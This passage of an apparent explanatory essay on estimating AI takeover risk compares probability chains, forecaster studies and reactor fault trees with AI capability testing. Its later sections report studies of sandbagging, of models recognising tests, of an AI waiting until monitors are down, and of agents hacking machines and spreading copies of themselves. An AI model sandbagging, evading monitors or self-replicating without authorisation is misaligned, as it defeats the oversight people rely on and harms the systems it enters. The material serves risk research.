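| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| They invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| They massively expand the production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
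| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that any framework which multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argued that theirs was fair because they had kept the steps general enough to cover many kinds of AI and had adjusted their probabilities to assume that earlier steps succeed. For example, they thought that a world close to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world, so their 46% for that step is far higher than it would have been without that assumption. They lowered some other probabilities because they expected such a world to face a higher risk of war and restrictive laws.

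One critic replied that the steps could compensate for one another. For example, if someone finds algorithms much more efficient than the human brain, AI can be cheap to run even on mediocre chips. He said the estimate was like judging whether the sum of five random quantities will be above average by requiring each of the five to be above average. Five dice have a 50% chance of totalling more than their average of 17.5, but only a 3% chance of all showing four or more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders denied reasoning this way. They said they had allowed for algorithms far better than the brain, and had already accounted for the links between steps in their conditional probabilities.

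The critic also couldn't tell what the 60% in the first step referred to. It referred to algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power. An AI that learns in a realistic amount of time has already overcome part of the obstacle in the second step, so that step's 40% may count some of the same difficulty twice. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer defended the 40% by arguing that an AI invented in 2038 would have only a few years to learn everything before the deadline, and that many skills require slow practice in the real world. Self-driving cars, for example, had learned more slowly than human teenagers despite huge investment. The critic expected thousands of copies of the AI to practise in parallel and share what they learned.

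Another reader noticed a problem with the order of the steps. If the first five have all happened by 2043, then no war or law prevented them. And if they had only a 1% chance of happening by then, they probably happened just before the deadline, which leaves very little time for anything to go wrong afterwards. The last five probabilities should therefore be close to 100%, unless the first five describe what would happen in a world without interruptions. The objection is sound, but removing the last five steps only raises the total to 1.1%.

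Most of the disagreement is therefore about the first five steps, especially the cost of running the AI. Raising the estimate for that step alone from 16% to 80% would raise the total fivefold, to 2%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought a total above 10% would require unreasonably high probabilities for the steps. Ten steps at about 79% each would give a total of about 10%, and whether 79% is unreasonable depends on how likely each step is once the others have happened.

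None of the ten steps is settled yet. By December 2026 no war, pandemic or depression had derailed AI development. The estimate gave a 60% chance of avoiding all three, and if the danger is spread evenly over twenty years, getting through the first three years raises this only to about 65%. AI systems have become much better at software and mathematics since 2023, which is good evidence for the first step but weaker evidence for the second and fourth, which depend on physical work. One of the two writers could not imagine how AI would become the world's best swimming teacher by practising on children. Current AI prices are easy to look up, but they cover only tasks AI can already do, and the third step concerns the price of a system that can do almost everything.

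The 0.4% is also a poor guide to the risk of takeover by 2043. An AI could be dangerous even if it cost more than $25 an hour and couldn't teach swimming. Using the 0.4% as the probability of Carlsmith's first premise would replace his requirement with a much stricter one.

Sanders had a better forecasting record than most people who write about AI, including a top prize in a technology forecasting tournament with about 10,000 participants. The critic said that good results from this kind of calculation in practice would outweigh his theoretical objections, and asked what sort of questions Sanders had answered. Many of the questions were about inventions and scientific discoveries, but Sanders advised against giving his record much weight. His record would support the method only if he had used it to make those forecasts.

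### Conditional forecasts by sceptics and worriers

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, of the Forecasting Research Institute, tried to find out which events would change people's minds about AI risk. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 AI experts who were concerned about it. The participants read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours, and their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned participants spent a median of 31 hours, and their median estimate fell from 25% to 20%.

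The participants looked for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change their estimates for 2100. A crux requires a forecast of the risk under each answer. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% and sees a one-in-three chance that AI will pass a certain test by 2030. If a pass would raise her estimate to 26%, a fail should lower it to 17%, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20%. This is the same calculation as for the late flight, and it includes both outcomes.

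One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics were mostly unmoved by theoretical arguments but said they would take such a demonstration seriously. The concerned group would worry less if several more years passed without one. On average, though, answering one of the top questions would close only about 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between the two sides. A list of dangerous capabilities can therefore give both sides something to watch for without bringing them close to agreement.

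The concerned and sceptical participants agreed about one early step. The median participant in each group gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Good Judgment's superforecasters likewise differed from Carlsmith mainly over what happens after people deploy AI systems.

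Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments helped much in predicting the future. A person can distrust a long argument for catastrophe without multiplying the probabilities of its steps, so this finding is compatible with the usual complaint that counting steps makes the risk look too small. One reader of the study pointed out that the concerned group began its summary with the claim that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right". Another suggested that people who predict a break with the past need a long argument, while people who expect things to go on as before can point to history.

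The study did not measure how the cruxes were related. An AI that seeks power in tests in 2030 is probably also more likely to be able to write and deploy other AI systems, so the two findings together might change people's minds by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. The institute's AI Conditional Trees project addresses part of this problem by arranging experts' conditional forecasts in a tree.

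### Why a few famous failures are weak evidence

Kaufman asked Yudkowsky for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy, and he also defended his own cryonics estimate. He had deliberately left out alternative routes because every one suggested to him seemed much less likely than the main one. He also resented the suggestion that he wanted cryonics to fail. Two friends had mostly convinced him that it would work, and he became much more sceptical only when he multiplied the steps to find out why he still had doubts. His account suggests that multiplying can lower a person's estimate. We can't yet tell whether the lower estimate was better, because nobody has revived a frozen patient or shown that it is impossible.

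Kaufman's request was reasonable, because people remember the forecasts that failed. Morris notes that Silver compared Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, two earlier outsiders whose campaigns failed. A six-stage argument against either of them would have seemed right afterwards, and nobody would cite it now. If a forecaster gives 50 outsiders a 2% chance each, one of them should win on average even if every probability is correct. To find a bias, a study would have to collect multi-step forecasts before the outcomes were known, add up the probabilities, and compare the total with the number of events that happened.

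*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* proposes a small experiment of this kind. Four forecasters would spend 20 minutes on each question, sometimes multiplying steps and sometimes not, and could make 70 forecasts in less than six hours. With so few forecasts, the experiment could detect only a very large bias. Suppose the 35 multi-step forecasts average 20%, but such events really happen 30% of the time. We would then expect ten or eleven events instead of the seven forecast, but chance alone could easily change the count by three. A convincing result would require several hundred forecasts.

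The later steps in a chain are even harder to check, because a conditional forecast can be scored only when its condition comes true. If 64 candidates each had a 50% chance of passing each of six stages, only about two would reach the sixth. Yudkowsky's complaint is mainly about those late steps.

Forecasts of takeover have all these problems and are about a single event, decades away. If there has been no takeover by 2070, a person who said 0.4% will have done only slightly better than one who said 5%, since both thought it unlikely. Results from election forecasting may not apply to takeover. Political forecasters have polls and dozens of earlier campaigns to go on, which is why Wang could say that the data had favoured Trump, but nobody has comparable data on AI takeover. MacGregor and Armstrong found that decomposition helped most when direct estimates were wild. That might be a reason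 to use it here, but only if people know more about the steps than about the outcome.

Most of the questions in Rosenberg and colleagues' study will have answers in 2030, which will show whether the sceptics or the concerned group made better short-term forecasts about AI. The researchers leave open how much that accuracy should count in the two groups' disagreement about 2100.

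## Fault trees and networks in place of a single chain

A forecaster who distrusts a single chain of steps can still break takeover into parts. Like a nuclear reactor or aircraft accident, takeover could happen in several ways, and one cause could disable several safeguards at once. Engineers who study such accidents developed diagrams that represent both problems. The diagrams correct some of the errors in conjunctive estimates, but in nuclear power the results could still be very uncertain, even when the parts were pumps and valves that engineers could test.

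### Gates, path sets and cut sets

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event at the top and works down to its causes through gates. All the causes below an AND gate must happen for the event above it to happen, while any one cause below an OR gate is enough. If the causes are independent, the probability of the event above an AND gate is the product of their probabilities, and the probability of the event above an OR gate is one minus the probability that none of the causes happens. A plain list of required capabilities is a fault tree with one AND gate and no OR gates.

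Drawing the tree helps a forecaster notice when the same cause appears in two places. Suppose an AI needs computing power and protection from being shut down. It could get computing power by hacking or by renting it, and protection by hacking or by persuading its overseers. Hacking, renting and persuasion each have an independent 50% chance of working, and hacking provides both things if it works. If hacking fails, the AI needs both renting and persuasion to work, so its overall chance of success is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5%. Multiplying the 75% probabilities of the two OR gates gives only about 56%, because it treats the gates as independent even though hacking appears under both.

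A path set is a combination of capabilities and events that suffices for takeover. The smallest path sets in this example are hacking alone and renting plus persuasion. A cut set here is a combination whose absence blocks every pathway. The smallest cut sets are hacking plus renting and hacking plus persuasion, so no defence can block every pathway without stopping hacking.

Reactor analysts instead use "cut set" to mean a combination of failures that causes an accident, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term the same way. The meanings differ because reactor analysts study how a safe plant can fail, whereas this section studies how a takeover can fail.

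| What the AI needs | Smallest path sets | Smallest cut sets |
|---|---|---|
| All four capabilities, one way to get each | One, containing all four | Four, each containing one capability |
| Any three of the four capabilities | Four, each containing three | Six, each containing two |
| All four capabilities, two ways to get each | 16, each containing one way per capability | Four, each containing both ways to get one capability |

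A capability is necessary for takeover only if it forms a cut set by itself. Calling every item on a list necessary therefore implies that the list looks like the first row.

### Event trees and Bayesian networks

An event tree works forwards from an initial event and branches wherever a safeguard might work or fail. Suppose a reactor's cooling pipe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting each year, and the emergency cooling fails in 1 out of 100 such cases. The chance that the fuel melts is then 1 in 100,000 each year. The next branch would cover whether the building around the reactor holds. Analysts often use fault trees to estimate how likely each safeguard is to fail, and event trees to combine the results.

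An event tree also includes the branches that a chain leaves out. In an earlier example, futures without a warning disaster accounted for most of the takeover risk, and the chain left them out.

A Bayesian network represents shared causes more directly. Each uncertain fact is a node, arrows run from causes to effects, and each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. In the earlier example of a common cause, arrows run from the AI's general strength to each of the four capabilities. The network needs nine numbers, one for the chance that the AI is strong and two for each capability. Without a known structure, the same five yes-or-no facts would need 31.

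According to Jackson and colleagues, the main advantages of such networks are that they make the causal structure explicit and let analysts update the estimate on new evidence, such as a benchmark result or an incident. One limitation is that the arrows cannot form a loop. Money can help an AI obtain computing power, and computing power can help it earn money, so a modeller has to divide this process into time periods, each with its own nodes.

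### Both corrections together

The forecaster's plain chain gave a 6.25% chance that an AI has all four capabilities. Giving the AI two ways to get each capability raised this to 31.6%, and adding a common cause to the plain chain instead raised it to 32.8%. A network can include both changes. The AI is again equally likely to be strong or weak. Each way of getting a capability works 90% of the time for a strong AI and 10% for a weak one, and the ways are independent once the AI's strength is known.

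A strong AI gets each capability with probability 1 − 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 0.99, and a weak one with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>2</sup> = 0.19. The chance of all four is therefore

0.5 × 0.99<sup>4</sup> + 0.5 × 0.19<sup>4</sup> = 0.481, or 48.1%.

Of 1,600 equally likely futures, about 770 now contain an AI with all four capabilities, and it is a strong AI in all but one of them.

Each correction alone multiplies the original estimate by five, but together they multiply it by only 7.7 because their effects overlap. With one way to get each capability, a strong AI already gets all four about 66% of the time, and adding the second ways raises this to 96%. Even with the second ways, a weak AI gets all four only about 0.1% of the time.

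The size of the overlap depends on how closely the capabilities are linked.

| Chance that each way works, for a strong and a weak AI | One way to get each capability | Two ways to get each | Increase from the second way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% (no link) | 6.25% | 31.6% | 5.1 times |
| 70% and 30% | 12.4% | 37.7% | 3.0 times |
| 90% and 10% | 32.8% | 48.1% | 1.5 times |
| 100% and 0% (complete link) | 50% | 50% | None |

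Each way has a 50% chance of working overall in every row, so someone who knows only that could defend any figure in the table. The evidence from AI benchmarks is too indirect to show which row is right. As before, the figures for two ways assume that a failed first attempt doesn't get the AI caught.

### A test on nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. American commercial reactors of the types it covered had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without any fuel melting, so the study, like estimates of AI takeover, had no past cases to count. It did have data on how often pumps, valves and operators fail.

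About 60 people, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on the study over three years. They examined thousands of possible accidents and put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. They thought the true probability could be as high as one in 4,000 or as low as one in 100,000.

Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the Commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that its stated range was too narrow.

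Common causes were one of the main reasons for using fault trees and networks in place of a single chain. If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a one in 100 chance, its probability is one in a million. If there is also a one in 10,000 chance that a fire causes all three, the accident becomes about 100 times more likely.

The study's treatment of control rods, which stop a reactor's chain reaction, shows how hard this was to estimate. The study needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts, so three independent rods would fail together once in a trillion. In a second model, all three rods fail in 1% of the cases where one does, which gives one in a million. The study used the geometric mean of the two, one in a billion. The ordinary average would have been about one in two million, 500 times higher. Lewis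 and colleagues wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." Bates's 1.6% estimate of AI risk also depends on the choice between the geometric mean and the ordinary average.

The reviewers preferred a later analysis based on a real event. During a test at a German reactor, operators had found the whole shutdown system inoperable. One such failure in 659 reactor-years implied that the system would fail about six of every 100,000 times a reactor needed it. That rate was four to five times the study's estimate, but the correction was much smaller than the argument about averages might suggest.

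A common cause can disable several supposedly independent safety systems, as a fire did at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. An employee started the fire by mistake, and it disabled several systems partly because the builders had not kept the systems' cables far enough apart. After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves, and their only source of extra cooling water was a pump meant for another purpose. They repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely. A reader of the *Reactor Safety Study* would not have picked out fire as an important cause of accidents.

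An appendix to the study then put the chance that such a fire would melt the core at one in 300. Part of this calculation assumed that the last four valves had failed at random, which implied a 63% chance that they would fail earlier than they did. In fact they failed because the tank of compressed air that worked them ran out, and the calculation left this out. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the same mathematics would give a car that travels 250 miles on a full tank about a 15% chance of travelling 500 on the next one.

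The fire also gave a reason to think that the study had overstated the risk. Operators saved the reactor by improvising, and the study's main calculations made little allowance for improvisation because nobody knew how to quantify it. Someone modeling a takeover has the same difficulty quantifying how people would respond to an AI that is getting out of control.

### Comparing the prediction with the accident record

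The Commission accepted the review group's findings. WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the Commission as saying that it no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk reliable. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* defended the estimate, concluding that the study's figures were at most four times too low and most likely 12 times too high. But it also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, so both sides agreed that the study had understated its uncertainty.

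*WASH-1400* (1981), published in the journal Nuclear Technology, compared the predicted core-melt probability with the operating record of commercial and US Navy reactors, and argued that the prediction could not be an underestimate. Engineers learned only in the following years, when they examined the inside of the reactor at Three Mile Island, that about half its core had melted in the 1979 accident.

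The later record looks worse for the study. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core melts, or one for every 1,900 reactor-years. The predicted rate would have produced about one melt in those roughly 19,000 reactor-years. Even at the top of the study's range, one melt per 4,000 reactor-years, the chance of ten or more would be only about 2%.

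That comparison is not a fair test, because the study covered large American water-cooled power reactors and many of the ten melts happened at experimental reactors. Most also happened in the industry's early years, so the observed rate depends heavily on the period an analyst chooses. It also depends on whether the analyst counts Fukushima, where three cores melted in 2011 after a single tsunami, as one accident or three. Counting three treats the melts as separate evidence about the rate, while counting one leaves out two destroyed reactors.

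Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, used Bayesian statistics to compare the industry's risk assessments with the accident record. Raju found that the accidents rule out those assessments with very high confidence, even under reasonable assumptions about changing safety standards. The analysis relies on simplifying assumptions about how accidents are distributed. It is stronger evidence against the industry's low figures in general than against the 1975 estimate, but together with the ten melts it suggests that underestimation is the more likely error.

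The study was more successful at identifying important sources of risk, which included small leaks, human error and "transients" (disturbances that require a shutdown). Lewis and colleagues complained in September 1978 that the regulator's priorities did not reflect this finding. Six months later, all three contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. A fault tree can therefore identify the right weaknesses even if its final probability is wrong by a factor of ten.

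### Risk models for AI

Researchers have tried several times to build such models for AI. In 2017 the risk analysts Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum drew a fault tree of the ways an AI that repeatedly improves itself could become superintelligent and cause a catastrophe. They intended the tree as a foundation for later calculations, and its main contribution was its structure.

In 2023 another group turned Carlsmith's six premises into an interactive computer model. Users could enter their own probabilities or those of Carlsmith's reviewers, and could replace single figures with distributions that reflected how much the reviewers disagreed. The model covered takeover and took all its numbers from people's judgments, but its core was still a chain. Workshop participants who discussed it found that the step requiring a trillion dollars of damage fitted badly with a quiet coup by manipulation and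 economic pressure. They also noted that some careful developers might have safe systems even if alignment is hard, and that those systems could help with defence. To assign a probability to Carlsmith's next premise, a forecaster has to average over worlds with and without such defenders, whereas an event tree would put them on separate branches.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) presents flowcharts for six risks, including sudden and gradual loss of control. Each flowchart traces an example scenario from a hazard through an event to the resulting harm. In the biological weapons example, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, and the event is the release of a pathogen. The flowcharts are meant to show where someone could intervene, and they include no probabilities. Like TakeOverBench's four scenarios, they don't show how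 much of the total risk they cover.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, produce numerical risk estimates. For each of a set of representative scenarios, they estimate how many groups attempt this type of attack, how often each group tries, how likely each tactic is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. They first estimate these without AI, then estimate how much a model with a given benchmark score would change them. The estimates come from experts, who answer separately, then discuss and revise their answers, and from language models. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from the resulting ranges to produce a distribution of the total risk.

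Suppose ten criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the damage rises to $80 million. These figures are invented, but police and insurers have records that could support real estimates.

Murray and colleagues intend the method to work for loss of control too, but so far they have applied it extensively only to cyberattacks. Extending it to takeover would be difficult because AI takeover has no non-AI equivalent to supply a baseline rate, and nobody knows how many attempts to expect per year. Unlike a cyberattack, a successful takeover could also happen only once. The required tactics still form a chain within each scenario, so the estimators must allow for causes that affect several steps. If the computer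 draws related values independently, it will repeat the mistake in Bates's simulation.

In a September 2026 paper, Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop with 22 experts and compare an approach based on scenarios with one based on Bayesian networks. They cover misuse of AI for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and some kinds of loss of control. They set out open questions but do not build a complete model of any risk. The EU's code of practice asks developers to use "state of the art" methods for risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what those are. None of these efforts has yet produced a quantified fault tree or network for takeover that anyone could check the way reviewers checked the reactor study.

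### Unlisted pathways, adversaries and missing data

No fault tree can include every possible cause, and Lewis and colleagues thought it was enough to show that the omitted ones contribute little to the risk. A large release of radioactivity from a reactor could come only from melting fuel, so engineers could start from the few ways in which fuel overheats and work backwards. By 1978 they could also check several hundred reactor-years of operation for warning signs of kinds of accident they had left out. AI takeover has no known physical requirement that narrows the possible causes as much, and no comparable operating record. Jackson and colleagues doubt that the traditional methods will work for AI without substantial changes, because those methods assume that analysts can specify most failures in advance.

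Some accidents also have no failed component to put in a fault tree. Chin draws on the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that small events in a complex, closely connected system can combine into a disaster even if every component appears to work as intended. Many AI agents trading, negotiating and managing infrastructure might form such a system. Chin recommends traditional risk methods for simple causal pathways, and methods that study the whole system for the rest.

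A harder problem is that an AI seeking power, unlike a pump, would choose when and how to act. Suppose two monitoring systems are each out of action 1% of the time, independently. An AI that acts at a random moment has a one in 10,000 chance of finding both out of action. But if their status changes hourly and the AI can observe it, the AI can wait for an hour when both are out, which happens about once every 14 months on average. A fault tree with accurate failure rates for both monitors would therefore still underestimate the risk.

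The *Reactor Safety Study* left out sabotage for a similar reason, and Lewis and colleagues agreed that nobody could estimate its probability with any confidence. Nearly every pathway to takeover involves something like sabotage. A modeller can add the AI's decisions to the network and assume that the AI picks its best option, but then has to estimate what the AI knows and wants. The defenders will also adapt, as the operators at Browns Ferry did, and a tree drawn in advance is unlikely to include their best ideas.

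The last difficulty is estimating the probabilities in the tables. A node with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 of them. Assuming that each cause acts independently through an OR gate reduces this to about ten, but nobody has the data to check that assumption for takeover. Jackson and colleagues note that even experts struggle to give well-calibrated numbers for such networks. Lewis and colleagues accepted expert judgment for events that engineers knew from experience, and thought it could go badly wrong only where there was no experience at all, as with the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel. There is also no experience of most of the later steps in a takeover.

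Where data are missing, Lewis and colleagues recommended giving upper and lower limits instead of a single figure, and using the trees to find which combinations of events lead to an accident. For the four capabilities, the limits would be 6.25% and 50%, even if the forecaster is sure of the 50% for each way of getting a capability and sure that no capability makes another less likely. That range is too wide to settle an argument about the size of the risk. But the combinations, called cut sets, do not depend on the probabilities, so she can still use the tree to see that blocking one way of getting a capability achieves little while the other remains open.

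## What a failed capability test shows about takeover risk

Suppose a developer tests its newest AI model for the forecaster's four capabilities and finds that it is bad at persuasion. This result rules out takeover by the model only if every pathway to takeover requires persuasion and the test would have detected the ability in any model that had it. Even then, the result applies only to the tested model, with the tools it had at the time.

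### From a failed test to a lower risk

A failed test still lowers the risk estimate when these conditions don't fully hold. The forecaster gave the model a 50% chance of being persuasive enough. Suppose one in five models with this ability fail the test, as do all models without it. Of 1,000 such models, 500 have the ability, and 100 of those fail. The 500 without it also fail. Of the 600 models that fail, 100 have the ability, so a failed test lowers the chance that the model has it from 50% to one in six.

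If takeover requires all four capabilities, the failed test lowers the forecaster's estimate from 6.25% to 2.1%. A model with all four would fail this test 20% of the time, compared with 60% for models in general, so the failure divides her estimate by three. If a common cause had raised her estimate to 32.8%, the failure would still divide it by three, leaving 10.9%.

A failed persuasion test is less reassuring if an AI could take over without persuasion. If any three of the four capabilities are enough, and they are independent, her estimate falls only from 31.3% to 18.8%. Even failing a perfect test would leave a 12.5% chance that the model has the other three. No single missing capability would block all four of TakeOverBench's scenarios. A model that is bad at persuasion could also contribute to a takeover alongside a more persuasive one.

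### Four tests that each miss one time in five

Developers usually test for several capabilities, which gives them more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an AI has all four capabilities, and each of four tests has an independent 20% chance of missing the one it looks for. The chance that at least one capability appears to be absent is

1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup> = 0.59, or 59%.

Suppose each test independently detects its capability 80% of the time. A developer who released every model that failed at least one test would then release about 59% of the models that had all four capabilities. With eight capabilities and eight tests, the figure would be 83%. Under this rule, adding items to a capability list makes a dangerous model more likely to look safe, for much the same reason that adding steps to a chain lowers the estimated risk.

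Better tests would help, but to reduce the 59% to 5%, each of the four tests could miss only about 1.3% of the time. Alternatively, the developer could run two independent tests for each capability and assume that the model has the capability if it passes either one. That would reduce the 59% to 15%.

The developer could also restrict any model that passes at least one test. A model with all four capabilities would then avoid restriction only if it failed every test, which happens 0.16% of the time. But this rule would also restrict many models that could not take over, such as a persuasive model with none of the other capabilities.

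The 0.16% figure holds only if the tests' errors are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that the model recognises the tests and deliberately fails them all, and that the tests are otherwise perfect. Each test still has a 20% chance of missing the capability, but the chance that all four miss it is also 20%. Adding more tests of the same kind would not reduce that chance.

### Why a model can fail a test of something it can do

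A model's score depends partly on how hard the testers try to bring out its abilities (elicitation). In hacking tests in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) let Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens, small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The model's performance was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected it to improve further with a larger token budget. An attacker or a runaway AI with more computing power might therefore succeed where the tested model failed.

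Sometimes a model fails a capability test because it refuses to take part. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked models to break into another computer and set up a working copy of an AI there. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and succeeded in 12 of the other 36. Its success rate was 33% when it tried, but 15% if refusals count as failures. A refusal is evidence about the model's propensity, but it provides little evidence of what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards or if it had its own reasons to try.

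A model that scores zero may also still have a small chance of success. The earlier GPT-5.1 failed all 85 runs in which it did not refuse. A model with a true success rate of 1% would have a 43% chance of getting the same result. If that model could make 100 independent attempts without anyone stopping it, it would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A low score should therefore be more reassuring if people would notice and respond to the failures.

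Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is the hardest problem to solve with more testing. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. One research priority in the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is to develop tests that still work when a model recognises them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger covert capabilities, than the company believes.

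Sandbagging requires some of the abilities that developers test for, since a model has to realise it is being tested and hide what it is doing. Good evidence that a model lacks situational awareness would therefore make it more likely that its failures on other tests are real. But a model with enough situational awareness might also deliberately fail the test of situational awareness.

### The evidence up to mid-2025

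In their October 2026 review, Uuk and colleagues examined how well 19 studies had tested eight properties relevant to loss of control. Three team members independently rated each study on three kinds of validity for each property it covered, then settled the ratings by majority vote.

- **Construct validity** is whether a study measures the property it is supposed to measure. A model that recognises a test question might have memorised it from its training data, without having any broader awareness of its situation.
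- **Content validity** is whether the study covers all the important parts of the property. A test of persuasion that uses only short debates leaves out long-term manipulation.
- **External validity** is whether the results would hold in other settings, especially in real use.

An "insufficient" rating on any of the three made a study's evidence "speculative". A study with mostly middling ratings counted as weak evidence for or against the property. Six of the eight properties were "weakly plausible", including persuasion and strategic deception. Situational awareness was "weakly implausible", and autonomous replication was "speculative" because the only two studies of it disagreed. No study received the top rating for external validity.

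The overall verdict on loss of control, "weakly plausible", rates only the evidence, so it could be the same whether the risk was 1% or 50%, as long as the studies were equally artificial. The verdict also depends on how strict the raters are. Uuk and colleagues estimate that stricter raters might have called six of the eight properties speculative, while more lenient raters might have called agency and strategic deception "highly plausible". Situational awareness could have been rated anywhere from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible".

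Better studies may not solve the problem of external validity. The most realistic test of whether an AI could survive on the internet would be to release it, which no responsible researcher would do. Uuk and colleagues suggest that evidence about the most dangerous properties may therefore never become very realistic, even if the capabilities exist.

The review covers only AI systems available up to mid-2025. It leaves out how the eight properties combine, because nobody has a validated model of this. Uuk and colleagues point out that even all eight together might not be enough for loss of control. They also warn that studying the properties separately could make the risk look smaller or larger than it is. For example, a model that seems unable to replicate itself when tested alone might manage it with ordinary tools such as web search.

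### Self-replication in 2026

Uuk and colleagues reviewed two studies of self-replication. In one, a model could usually copy itself when researchers gave it direct access to the target computer. The other, RepliBench, tested many of the necessary skills separately, and Uuk and colleagues counted its results as evidence that models still fell short of self-replication. Air and colleagues, of Palisade Research, have since combined hacking and copying in a single test. Their main results for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which exclude refusals, show how quickly a low score can become outdated.

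| Model | Released | Attempts | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 12 | 33% |

These models run on their developers' computers and had no access to their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so the researchers had them copy Qwen3.5-122B instead, an open-weight model anyone can download. The 81% therefore doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.6 could steal its own weights from Anthropic, which would require defeating the company's security.

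Qwen3.5-122B copied itself in 19% of its attempts, and a smaller Qwen model did so in 33%. The weights of such models are already public, so escaping from a developer is irrelevant for them. In a few successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from a public website.

The copies could also make further copies. In one run, an agent started on a computer in Canada, and its successors spread to machines in the US, Finland and India within 2 hours and 41 minutes. No human intervened until the researchers ended the experiment. In a separate series of tests, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first copy, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. Multiplying these rates gives about a 0.1% chance of making all three copies with one attempt at each, but ten independent attempts at each would raise the chance to about 25%. Which figure is more relevant depends on whether anyone would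 stop the AI after a failure.

These results show that current models can hack a weakly protected computer and install a working AI on it without help. They don't show whether the copies could survive in the real world, because each target had one easily exploited weakness and no other defences, and nobody tried to find or remove the copies. The researchers also told the models to replicate, so the tests measured capability, not propensity. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to measuring propensity, in which an agent has to keep a service running while an automated process repeatedly shuts parts of it down. The agent might respond by making unauthorised copies of itself.

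### Hacking a defended network

AI models became much better at hacking in 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected simulated network that had no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. Both succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168 per run.

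*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several reasons why the result could overstate the danger. The network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. AISI had to turn off one important security feature for technical reasons, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small and had no real users, and the models had only one narrow goal.

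AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, which makes sense in a test of capability but means the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with the released versions. The lack of defenders in the test matters more for takeover. An AI that has to hack many organisations will probably set off alarms in some of them, so the test could overstate the danger. It could also understate the models' ability, because AISI noted that they might have done even better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding them.

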